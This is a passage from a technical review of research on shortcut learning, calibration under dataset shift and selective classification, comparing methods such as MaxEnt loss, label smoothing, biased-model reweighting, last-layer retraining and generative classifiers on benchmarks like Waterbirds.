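Wald and colleagues also trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST. Average calibration error across the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy under shift. Calibration error is therefore a promising way to choose between networks without using the shifted test set, at least when colour is the only shortcut and the training domains differ in how well it predicts the label.

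### Maximum entropy under shift

CLOvE needs several domains and a record of which example came from which. Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024), in *MaxEnt Loss*, tried to improve calibration under shift without either. They start with focal loss, which discourages confident predictions much as cross-entropy with an entropy term does, and add constraints based on the training labels. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 have the numbers 0 to 9 and are equally common, the average class number is 4.5. With $\mu$ for that average and $\mu_y$ for the number of the true class, the version with constraints on the mean is

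$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}}+\lambda\Big[\sum_k k\,p_k-\mu+\sum_k k\,p_k-\mu_y\Big]$$

The idea is that predictions on unfamiliar inputs shouldn't stray too far from the overall class frequencies. But the class numbers are arbitrary, and an even split between classes 4 and 5 has the same average as an even split over all ten. (In the formula as printed, $\mu$ and $\mu_y$ are constants, so they don't affect the gradient. The code may penalise the distance from them instead.)

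Neo and colleagues tested the losses on corrupted photographs and on three datasets with natural shifts, including one of camera-trap pictures from new locations. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

| Test data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, focal | Accuracy, MaxEnt | ECE, ordinary | ECE, focal | ECE, MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 14.5% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
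| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 52.5% | 52.8% | 52.7% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | 25.2% | 24.4% | 22.0% | 15.7% | 13.9% | 10.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 82.7% | 15.5% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 52.2% | 53.4% | 53.9% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| FMoW | 64.9% | 64.9% | 65.6% | 39.8% | 33.1% | 5.6% |

Calibration improved on every dataset, while accuracy rose on four and fell on two, including a 3.2-point drop on Tiny ImageNet. Focal loss alone accounts for most of the calibration gain on corrupted CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and the camera traps, but on FMoW about 80% of the gain came with the constraints. Neo and colleagues warn that the method assumes class proportions are similar in training and in use, and they expect it to do poorly when the proportions differ greatly.

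*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of 420 networks trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner. Label smoothing combined with an entropy term gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities under shift, but improving calibration under shift often worsened it on data like the training set.

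The researchers no longer needed those training losses once they adjusted the outputs after training. For a single network, adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to fit the adjustment worked best. Several of the adjustments they tested, including temperature scaling, do not change any of the classifier's answers. A developer who needs better-calibrated probabilities under shift may therefore not have to train the classifier to be unsure.

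### How softer targets spoil the ranking

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of predictions by confidence, or vice versa. A classifier that is equally confident every time can be perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for deciding when to abstain. Conversely, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that raising the true probabilities to the thousandth power would ruin calibration but leave the ranking perfect.

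One experiment compared otherwise identical networks trained with different amounts of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet when the networks answered every time, but it made abstention less effective. To keep the error rate on answered photographs down to 1%, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every photograph.

The problem was worse under distribution shift. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept the 10% of answers with the highest confidence. Each row below covers 9,088 answers.

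| Smoothing $\varepsilon$ | Sketches among them | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate, photographs and sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

The smoothed networks kept more sketches and misclassified a larger share of those they kept. Even the lightest smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$, raised the error rate on kept sketches from 6.4% to 17.8%.

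Smoothing lowers every target but keeps the targets in order. If one photograph has a 95% chance of being a cow and another 60%, smoothing at 0.1 with two classes turns these into 90.5% and 59%. A network that matched those targets perfectly would still rank the first photograph higher. But real networks fit some inputs much better than others, and smoothing affects well-fitted and poorly fitted inputs differently, so it can change how the network ranks them.

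The gradients show how. If $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, the gradient on its logit is $p_k-q_k$ for ordinary cross-entropy and $p_k-(1-\varepsilon)q_k-\varepsilon/K$ with smoothing. The difference for the predicted class, which has the largest logit, is

$$\varepsilon\,(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong. Training moves logits against the gradient, so this extra term pushes the top logit down, and pushes hardest when the prediction is likely to be right.

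A network might label two photographs with a confidence of 0.9 each, when the first label has a 95% chance of being right and the second has a 30% chance. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, smoothing's extra push toward lower confidence is 0.095 on the first and 0.030 on the second. Smoothing thus lowers the confidence of the reliable answer more, so the unreliable one can end up ranked above it when confidence is used to decide when to abstain. *MaxSup* also identified this imbalance.

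The argument concerns gradients during training, but Xia and colleagues found a matching pattern in test data. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed network had larger top logits when it was wrong than when it was right. The ordinary network showed little difference.

This pattern also suggests a fix that leaves the network's answers unchanged. The developer divides the logits by their overall size, $\big(\sum_k|z_k|^p\big)^{1/p}$, and uses the largest result as the confidence instead of the softmax probability. Softmax gives logits of (5, 3, 3) and (8, 6, 6) the same probabilities, but with $p=2$ the new scores are 0.76 and 0.69. The larger logits, which more often accompany errors in a smoothed network, get the lower score. The new score greatly improved abstention in the smoothed networks and made little difference to the ordinary ones.

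Uniform-target training doesn't smooth the labels of intact inputs, so the same argument doesn't directly apply to it. The closest evidence is in *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which tested outlier exposure, where the uniform-target loss is applied to unrelated images. Confidence became worse at separating right from wrong answers on ordinary CIFAR images. AUROC fell for all three networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by between 0.05 and 2.1 points. The share of wrong answers that pass a threshold accepting 95% of the right ones rose more clearly, from 30.2% to 38.8% for one network on CIFAR-10 and from 56.6% to 63.0% for the same design on CIFAR-100.

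Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that outlier exposure made the network less confident in its correct predictions and made the internal features of each class cluster more tightly. They argue that this tighter clustering removes information about which examples are hard. Training that helps a network tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones can therefore make it harder to tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

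Their alternative puts unrelated images in an extra "reject" class, which resembles the "invalid" class that Gupta and colleagues used for ruined sentences. This improved little on ordinary training until they also blended the unrelated images with training images and split the labels in the same proportions. For instance, a blend of 60% cat and 40% unrelated image has a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "reject". The blends are closer than the unrelated images to the difficult cats that a classifier gets wrong.

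Training on shortcut inputs might work better for abstention than training on unrelated images, because a classifier trained to be unsure about a bare beach could also become less confident about a cow on a beach, as in the ten-example table. Testing this requires measuring how reliably the classifier gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on intact photographs, including ones with misleading backgrounds.

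### When abstaining widens the gap

Abstaining can further disadvantage the groups for which a shortcut is misleading. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets with known shortcuts and measured accuracy for each group, defined as a combination of label and shortcut. As the classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst group rose consistently on only one.

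In MultiNLI, negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". When the classifier abstained on half of the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, accuracy for the worst group, typically blond men, fell as the classifier abstained more often, because its more confident predictions for that group were more likely to be wrong.

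In another of the datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for medical devices. It then does worst on patients who have the fluid but no device, who may not have been diagnosed yet. If the classifier is confident that these patients are healthy, an abstention rule won't refer them to a doctor.

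Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with margins. An answer's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, with confidence measured as half the log-odds. Setting a threshold of $\tau$ removes every answer with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(t)$ is the share of margins at or below $t$, the accuracy on what remains is

$$\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

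Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results for $\tau=1$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 in a two-class problem.

| Average margin | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy after abstaining | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the first two groups most answers are right, so the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The accuracy gap between these groups still grows, from 24 points to 28. In the last group most of the confident answers are wrong, so abstaining removes a larger share of the right answers. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily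 if it starts below.

They then trained classifiers to minimise the loss of the worst group, which requires knowing each training example's group. Before any abstention, these classifiers' accuracy was much more equal across groups, and abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. Abstention works better after training has reduced reliance on the shortcut than as a substitute for that training. Evaluating a classifier trained to be unsure therefore means reporting accuracy and coverage separately for photographs where the shortcut is misleading, because an average could hide a rise in confident mistakes about cows on beaches.

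### Language models that detect the damage

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, tried to apply doubt only where a language model's internal state indicated a problem. They tested LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully hidden answer and reveals it over several steps instead of writing one word after another. Swapping characters in school maths problems reduced accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence only fell from 0.988 to 0.982, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers dropped from 0.666 to 0.575.

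The model's internal features did register the damage. A linear probe separated damaged questions from clean ones almost perfectly. Yadav and colleagues therefore used the probe's output to control a confidence penalty. For each position $i$ in the answer, let $g_i$ be the probe's corruption score from 0 to 1, $p_i$ the probability of the correct token (a word or part of one), and $\kappa_i$ the highest probability of any token. The penalty is the average of

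$$g_i\,(1-p_i)\,\kappa_i$$

When the probe gives 0.9, the penalty is 0.65 if the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one has 0.8, but only 0.08 if the correct token has a probability of 0.9. The penalty thus targets confident mistakes on damaged questions. It can fall when probability moves from one wrong token to several others or to the right one, so the model doesn't have to spread probability evenly.

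The full objective also included the ordinary loss on the correct answers and a consistency loss, which trains the model to give the same predictions on a damaged question as the original model gave on the clean one. These are the results on 400 damaged questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.2% | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| Temperature scaling | 37.2% | 0.133 | 0.575 |
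| Consistency loss | 40.5% | 0.581 | 0.637 |
| Full objective with penalty | 43.0% | 0.554 | 0.632 |
| Corruption probe used as the confidence | 37.2% | 0.012 | 0.533 |

The penalty failed at its purpose of improving how answers were ranked by confidence. It changed AUROC by −0.005, with an uncertainty range from −0.072 to 0.061. Accuracy was higher with the full objective than with the consistency loss alone, but the ordinary loss on correct answers could explain that. The probe had the lowest calibration error in the table but was nearly useless for choosing which answers to trust.

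Yadav and colleagues argue that a corruption score can't help because it describes the question and is nearly the same for every possible answer. That would explain why the score can't be used to choose between two answers to one question, but abstention compares answers to different questions, and information about the question can help there. A probe they trained on the question alone predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.647. A simpler explanation for the score's failure is that all the test questions had the same kind of damage, so detecting it did little to identify which answers were wrong.

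A probe trained to predict correctness from the internal features of the answer did help. Fitted only on damaged questions, it raised AUROC to 0.665 without changing the model. If the model answered only half of the questions, the error rate on those answers fell from 57.5% to 49.5%. However, the probe improved the ranking on only five of eleven benchmarks. On the maths problems, generating one more answer and checking whether it agreed worked better, with an AUROC of 0.711.

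*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. It rewards the model for answering answerable questions correctly and, on unanswerable ones, for abstaining and identifying what is missing. The model became better at abstaining and at identifying missing information, while still doing well on answerable questions. "I can't answer this" is a separate response, like the "invalid" class, so the model can abstain without assigning equal probability to every possible answer.

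Such training should be compared with filtering the original model's answers by confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on two separate sets of factual questions and at two confidence thresholds not used in training. It separates whether a model gets better at choosing which answers to give from whether it abstains reliably on a different dataset.

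## Do other ways of using a suspected shortcut work better?

On current evidence, two alternatives look stronger than uniform-target training. One uses a biased model to weight the training examples, and the other retrains the last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Each has raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds photographs by 10 points or more, but nobody appears to have compared either with uniform-target training on the same network and data. An advantage of uniform-target training is that it can, in principle, work when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

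All of these methods need outside knowledge. Suppose the outline and the background each match the animal in 90% of the training photographs. Nothing in those photographs shows which cue will fail elsewhere. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nuisances via Negativa* that, for every training method, there are cases like this where the resulting classifier does no better than guessing in some new setting. A classifier that used only the core evidence would be right 90% of the time in every setting. A method that seems to need no knowledge of the shortcut therefore either gets it from another source, such as the data used to choose its settings, or relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

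### Damaged inputs as a source of weights

The closest rival starts with the same damaged inputs as uniform-target training. Puli and colleagues train a biased model to predict the true label from the damaged copy $\tilde{x}$ of each input, so it learns how well the shortcut predicts the label. They then train the main network on intact inputs only, giving each one the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{b(y\mid\tilde{x})}$$

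where $p(y)$ is the frequency of the true class and $b$ is the biased model's probability for it. In the toy problem with blurry cows and camels, the biased model gives the true class 0.9 when the background matches and 0.1 when it doesn't. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5.

| Background | Outline | Photographs per 100 | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 0.56 | 40 |
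| Right | Wrong | 18 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 | 10 |

After weighting, the background predicts the correct label half the time and the outline 80% of the time. The best classifier for these data uses only the outline, however flexible the network is. The main network is never given a damaged picture, so detecting damage can't lower its loss.

This also makes badly chosen damage more harmful. If the biased model can still use the animal, the weights cancel out some of the core evidence too. Puli and colleagues checked for this by making a version of Waterbirds in which the background didn't predict the bird. A classifier got 86% of the intact photographs right, but only 58% after their 14-pixel patches were shuffled. Guessing gives 50%, so little core evidence was left at that patch size. On the original data, biased models trained on such patches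 were at least 85% accurate, so they must have relied mostly on the background.

The next table shows accuracy on two tests that reverse the training correlation. In the X-ray task, the network detects an enlarged heart, and the shortcut is the hospital dataset the image came from.

| What the biased model sees | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No biased model (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
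| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| Image with added noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Border only, centre masked | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| The true background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |

With shuffled patches or a masked centre, the method did almost as well on Waterbirds as when it was given the background of every training photograph. Accuracy was below 70% when the biased model was trained on undamaged photographs, so damaging them was essential. Puli and colleagues did use some knowledge of the shortcut to choose the settings, because they weighted the validation data to make the background uninformative.

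The same damage also improved Just Train Twice, which trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The method works only if most of those mistakes come from the shortcut. On the standard version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with ordinary training, 86.5% with Just Train Twice, and 89.0% with Just Train Twice when its first network was given images with shuffled patches. When the background matched the bird only 75% of the time in training, Just Train Twice reached 78.6% without the shuffling and 84.6% with it. The shuffling helped more here, probably because fewer of an ordinary network's mistakes came from the background.

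The gains were smaller on text. For HANS, Puli and colleagues trained the biased model on sentences whose three-word groups had been shuffled. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 66.7% with product-of-experts, and to 68.4% with a method that gives less weight to examples the biased model gets right. When the biased models were given the known HANS shortcuts instead, the two methods reached 66.3% and 69.3%. On the three ANLI sets, product-of-experts with shuffled sentences gained 0.6 to 1.7 points, but accuracy stayed below the 33% expected from guessing. Entropy training on scrambled sentences changed ANLI accuracy by a similarly small amount.

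Puli and colleagues discuss Qin and colleagues' training on shuffled patches but didn't run it, so there is no direct comparison between weighting examples and training toward a uniform target. The closest indirect comparison is with Fioresi and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, where an entropy term and two other losses raised worst-group accuracy by 9.5 points. Just Train Twice with shuffled patches raised it by 17 points, but its ordinary network started at 72.0%, compared with 50.0% in Fioresi and colleagues' experiment.

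### A uniform target against a teacher

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) compared a uniform target with a rival method on the same data, though it applied the target to every training image. Using linear probes on the inner layers, the study found that a network trained on data with a shortcut became confident at earlier layers than one trained on clean data, especially when the shortcut was noise spread over the whole image. One of its methods therefore uses the uniform target to push each layer's prediction towards an even split. The rival method trains the network to copy the layer-by-layer predictions of a "specialist teacher", a second network trained on images without the shortcut.

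They tested these methods on chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and on benign and malignant skin lesions. An artificial shortcut always accompanied one class during training but was equally common in both during testing. The figures are AUROC for separating positive from negative cases.

| Images | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Uniform target at inner layers | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
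| Chest X-rays | Noise | 0.489 | 0.635 | 0.689 |
| Chest X-rays | Square, fixed place | 0.533 | 0.677 | 0.747 |
| Chest X-rays | Square, random place | 0.554 | 0.673 | 0.763 |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 0.521 | 0.753 | 0.775 |
| Skin lesions | Square, fixed place | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.777 |
| Skin lesions | Square, random place | 0.612 | 0.696 | 0.807 |

The uniform target improved every result, by 0.08 to 0.23, which is a large effect for a method that uses no information about the shortcut. A penalty on the final output can't distinguish a shortcut from core evidence, but a penalty on early layers mainly affects cues that are easy to detect, as these shortcuts were. The early-layer penalty would be less suitable for tasks where the core evidence is the easy cue.

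The teacher did better in all six comparisons, but it was trained on clean images, a fifth of the original training set. If a developer has such images, they seem more useful than a uniform target. Even a teacher trained on 56 skin images substantially reduced reliance on the shortcut.

### Doubt on a separate output

Another option is to give the network a second output for the shortcut and train only that output to be unsure. Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, tried this on 9,674 images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from patients with lupus. Laboratories had coloured the tissue with one of four stains. A network trained only to name the stain was almost always right, so stain could easily have served as a shortcut. The main network used the same features for a lesion output and a stain output:

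$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{lesion}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stain}}$$

With stain labels and a negative $\mu$, training rewards wrong stain predictions. Stain accuracy fell below chance, and the lesion predictions became unstable, with their variation across 50 passes with randomly disabled units rising from about 0.06 to 0.5. When training instead maximised the entropy of the stain output, stain accuracy stayed at chance and the variation stayed at about 0.06. Lesion accuracy didn't change in either case.

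This result is weak evidence about accuracy under shift, because the network did not rely on stain in the first place. Lesion accuracy also stayed the same when a positive $\mu$ made the network better at identifying stains. Pathologists grade these lesions across all four stains, so the stain was probably a poor predictor of the diagnosis. The test slides also came from the same three hospitals as the training slides. A more informative experiment would use one stain for most of the diseased training images, then reverse that association in the test images.

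The experiment also does not show that entropy training removed stain information from the features. The stain output was already at chance with $\mu=0$, when it received no training. Without stain labels, its four numbers are not tied to the four stains, and it can return an even split by ignoring the features. The scene-adversarial loss in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* avoided this problem because its second classifier learned to identify the scene. Fitting a new probe to the frozen features, as Mendelson and Belinkov did for word overlap, would show whether the stain was still detectable.

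### Editing the shortcut out

*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, 2023) uses the uniform-target loss to train an image editor instead of the classifier. The editor changes each picture to make the classifier's prediction as even as possible across classes, while other losses preserve the rest of the picture. The classifier trains on both the original and edited pictures, with their true labels. If the classifier relies on grass to identify cows, the editor learns to remove the grass, and the classifier has to use the cow. Detecting that a picture was edited doesn't help the classifier, because it still has to predict the true label.

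In three of their four datasets, the shortcut correctly predicts the label for every training image. In the tests for those three, every image has the same averaged colour or patch. The last column shows results for ordinary training on the same images without the added shortcut.

| Training data | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Edited images | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits coloured by class | 18.8% | 12.5% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
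| CIFAR-10, patch colour shows class | 10.3% | 10.4% | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, patch position shows class | 10.0% | 10.0% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Actions in typical places (BAR) | 49.1% | 50.2% | 54.4% | – |

The entropy term was essential for handling the patches. In smaller networks, removing it cut accuracy from 69.2% to 16.0% when the shortcut was the patch's colour, and from 67.3% to 17.3% when the shortcut was its position. In the position case, the editor turned the patch brown but left it in place, so its position still showed the class.

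In these tests, the shortcut is uninformative but not misleading. The classifier also trains on the original images, so it still learns the shortcut and might follow it if a digit appeared in another class's colour. The BAR photographs are closer to that case because most of them show actions in unusual places. The gain there was 5.3 points, which only matched an older method that gives extra weight to exceptions to the shortcut.

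Methods that weight training examples need some examples where the shortcut fails. If the background matched every animal in the toy problem, the biased model would always give the true class a probability of 1, and every photograph would get the same weight of 0.5. Photographs with the animal painted out would still be useful. If the outline is right 80% of the time and $\lambda$ is above about 0.89, training on them with uniform targets makes the additive classifier follow the outline when it conflicts with the background, even though the training data contain no such conflicts. A flexible network could still rely on the background by detecting the paint and being unsure only when it is present.

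### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a trained network's features and fits a new final layer on data in which the shortcut is balanced across the classes. It can work only if the features already contain the core evidence. Like the additive classifier, a final layer adds up its inputs, so it can't limit its use of grass to photographs that contain an animal unless some feature already combines grass with the presence of an animal.

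Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, add a search for the shortcut. They take held-out examples that a trained network classified confidently, including ones it got wrong, and look for what the examples with the same prediction have in common. If it labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", their shared features may describe water. The method finds a small set of directions in feature space, written as the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each feature vector $v$ onto them:

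$$s=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

It chooses the directions so that $s$ alone leads to the network's prediction. It then retrains the last layer to minimise the loss on the full features divided by the loss on $s$. These are the worst-group accuracies, with no shortcut labels for any method:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Chest X-rays | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
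| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on all five datasets, but plain last-layer retraining came within about three points of it on every dataset except CelebA. Average accuracy fell on three datasets, with the largest drop on the X-rays, from 90.8% to 79.0%.

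It is less clear why the extra term helps. Suppose the shortcut points to the right class in half the selected examples. A last layer that ignores the shortcut has a loss of 0.69 on $s$. One that follows it with 0.9 confidence has a loss of 0.11 on half the examples and 2.30 on the rest, or 1.20 on average. Dividing by the loss on $s$ therefore favours following the shortcut, and only the ordinary loss on the full features opposes this. A uniform target on $s$ would favour ignoring the shortcut. In the X-ray ablation, the extra term improved accuracy even when the directions were random, much as random keywords had worked in MASKER.

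The choice of held-out data matters at least as much. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, the background doesn't predict the bird, so retraining on those photographs uses balanced data without needing background labels. When Zheng and colleagues instead took the examples from the training set, where the background does predict the bird, ShortcutProbe barely improved on ordinary training.

### Modelling the whole input

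Generative classifiers change the learning problem. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues train a model of what the inputs in each class look like, $p(x\mid y)$, and choose the class under which the input is most probable. A model of cow photographs therefore has to account for the cow as well as the grass. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to the photograph, have the model predict that noise for each class in turn, and choose the class with the smallest error. For text, they use a language model and start each sequence with a marker for the class.

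Using a generative classifier doesn't automatically remove the shortcut. In the toy problem, a cow has a camel-like outline on grass with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a camel does with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so a perfect generative classifier answers "cow", as the ordinary one does. If the outline were right 95% of the time, the probabilities would be 0.045 and 0.095, and it would answer "camel". A generative classifier is, however, more likely than an ordinary one to learn reliable core evidence when that evidence exists. In an artificial task with a steady core feature, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse both in distribution and under shift.

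They trained every network from scratch and chose settings using only data like the training set. "Under shift" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy in the worst-performing region in later years for FMoW.

| Dataset | In distribution, ordinary | In distribution, generative | Under shift, ordinary | Under shift, generative |
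|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The 47-point gain on Waterbirds is the largest in this comparison, but an ordinary network with pretrained weights scored 80.3% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, slightly more than the generative classifier. The CivilComments gain may come partly from a different cut-off between toxic and harmless, because in-distribution accuracy fell by almost 11 points. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size doesn't explain the difference there. The main practical drawback is speed, because the diffusion classifier needs several passes through the network for every possible class. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much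 computation to be practical.

### Comparing the methods

Waterbirds is the closest these studies have to a shared benchmark, but worst-group accuracy on it after ordinary training ranges from 32.2% to 80.3%. That spread is larger than the gain from any of the methods, so comparing final scores between papers is misleading. For example, last-layer retraining reached 90.3% with pretrained features and balanced validation data, but only 31.6% when Li and colleagues trained from scratch and balanced only the classes.

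In the table, only rows with the same source and the same test are directly comparable.

| Method | Knowledge or data it needs | Test | Ordinary → method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy on empty backgrounds, with two other losses | Shortcut inputs | Waterbirds, worst group | 50.0% → 59.5% | Fioresi and colleagues |
| Weights from a biased model | Damage that removes core evidence | Waterbirds, reversed backgrounds | 68.0% → 86.9% | Puli and colleagues |
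| Just Train Twice | Shortcut labels for validation | Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0% → 86.5% | Puli and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice, shuffled patches | The same, plus suitable damage | Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0% → 89.0% | Puli and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out data with a balanced shortcut | Waterbirds, worst group | 80.3% → 90.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ShortcutProbe | Held-out data with a balanced shortcut | Waterbirds, worst group | 80.3% → 90.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
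| Last-layer retraining | Class labels only | Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% → 31.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Generative classifier | Steady core evidence | Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% → 79.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Edited images | A shortcut that the network learns first | Actions in unusual places | 49.1% → 54.4% | Duboudin and colleagues |
| Uniform target at inner layers | A shortcut that is easy to detect | X-rays, fixed square (AUROC) | 0.533 → 0.677 | Boland and colleagues |
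| Specialist teacher | Some images without the shortcut | X-rays, fixed square (AUROC) | 0.533 → 0.747 | Boland and colleagues |
| Entropy on a stain output | A suspected shortcut, but no labels for it | Kidney lesions, no shift | No change | Daouk and colleagues |
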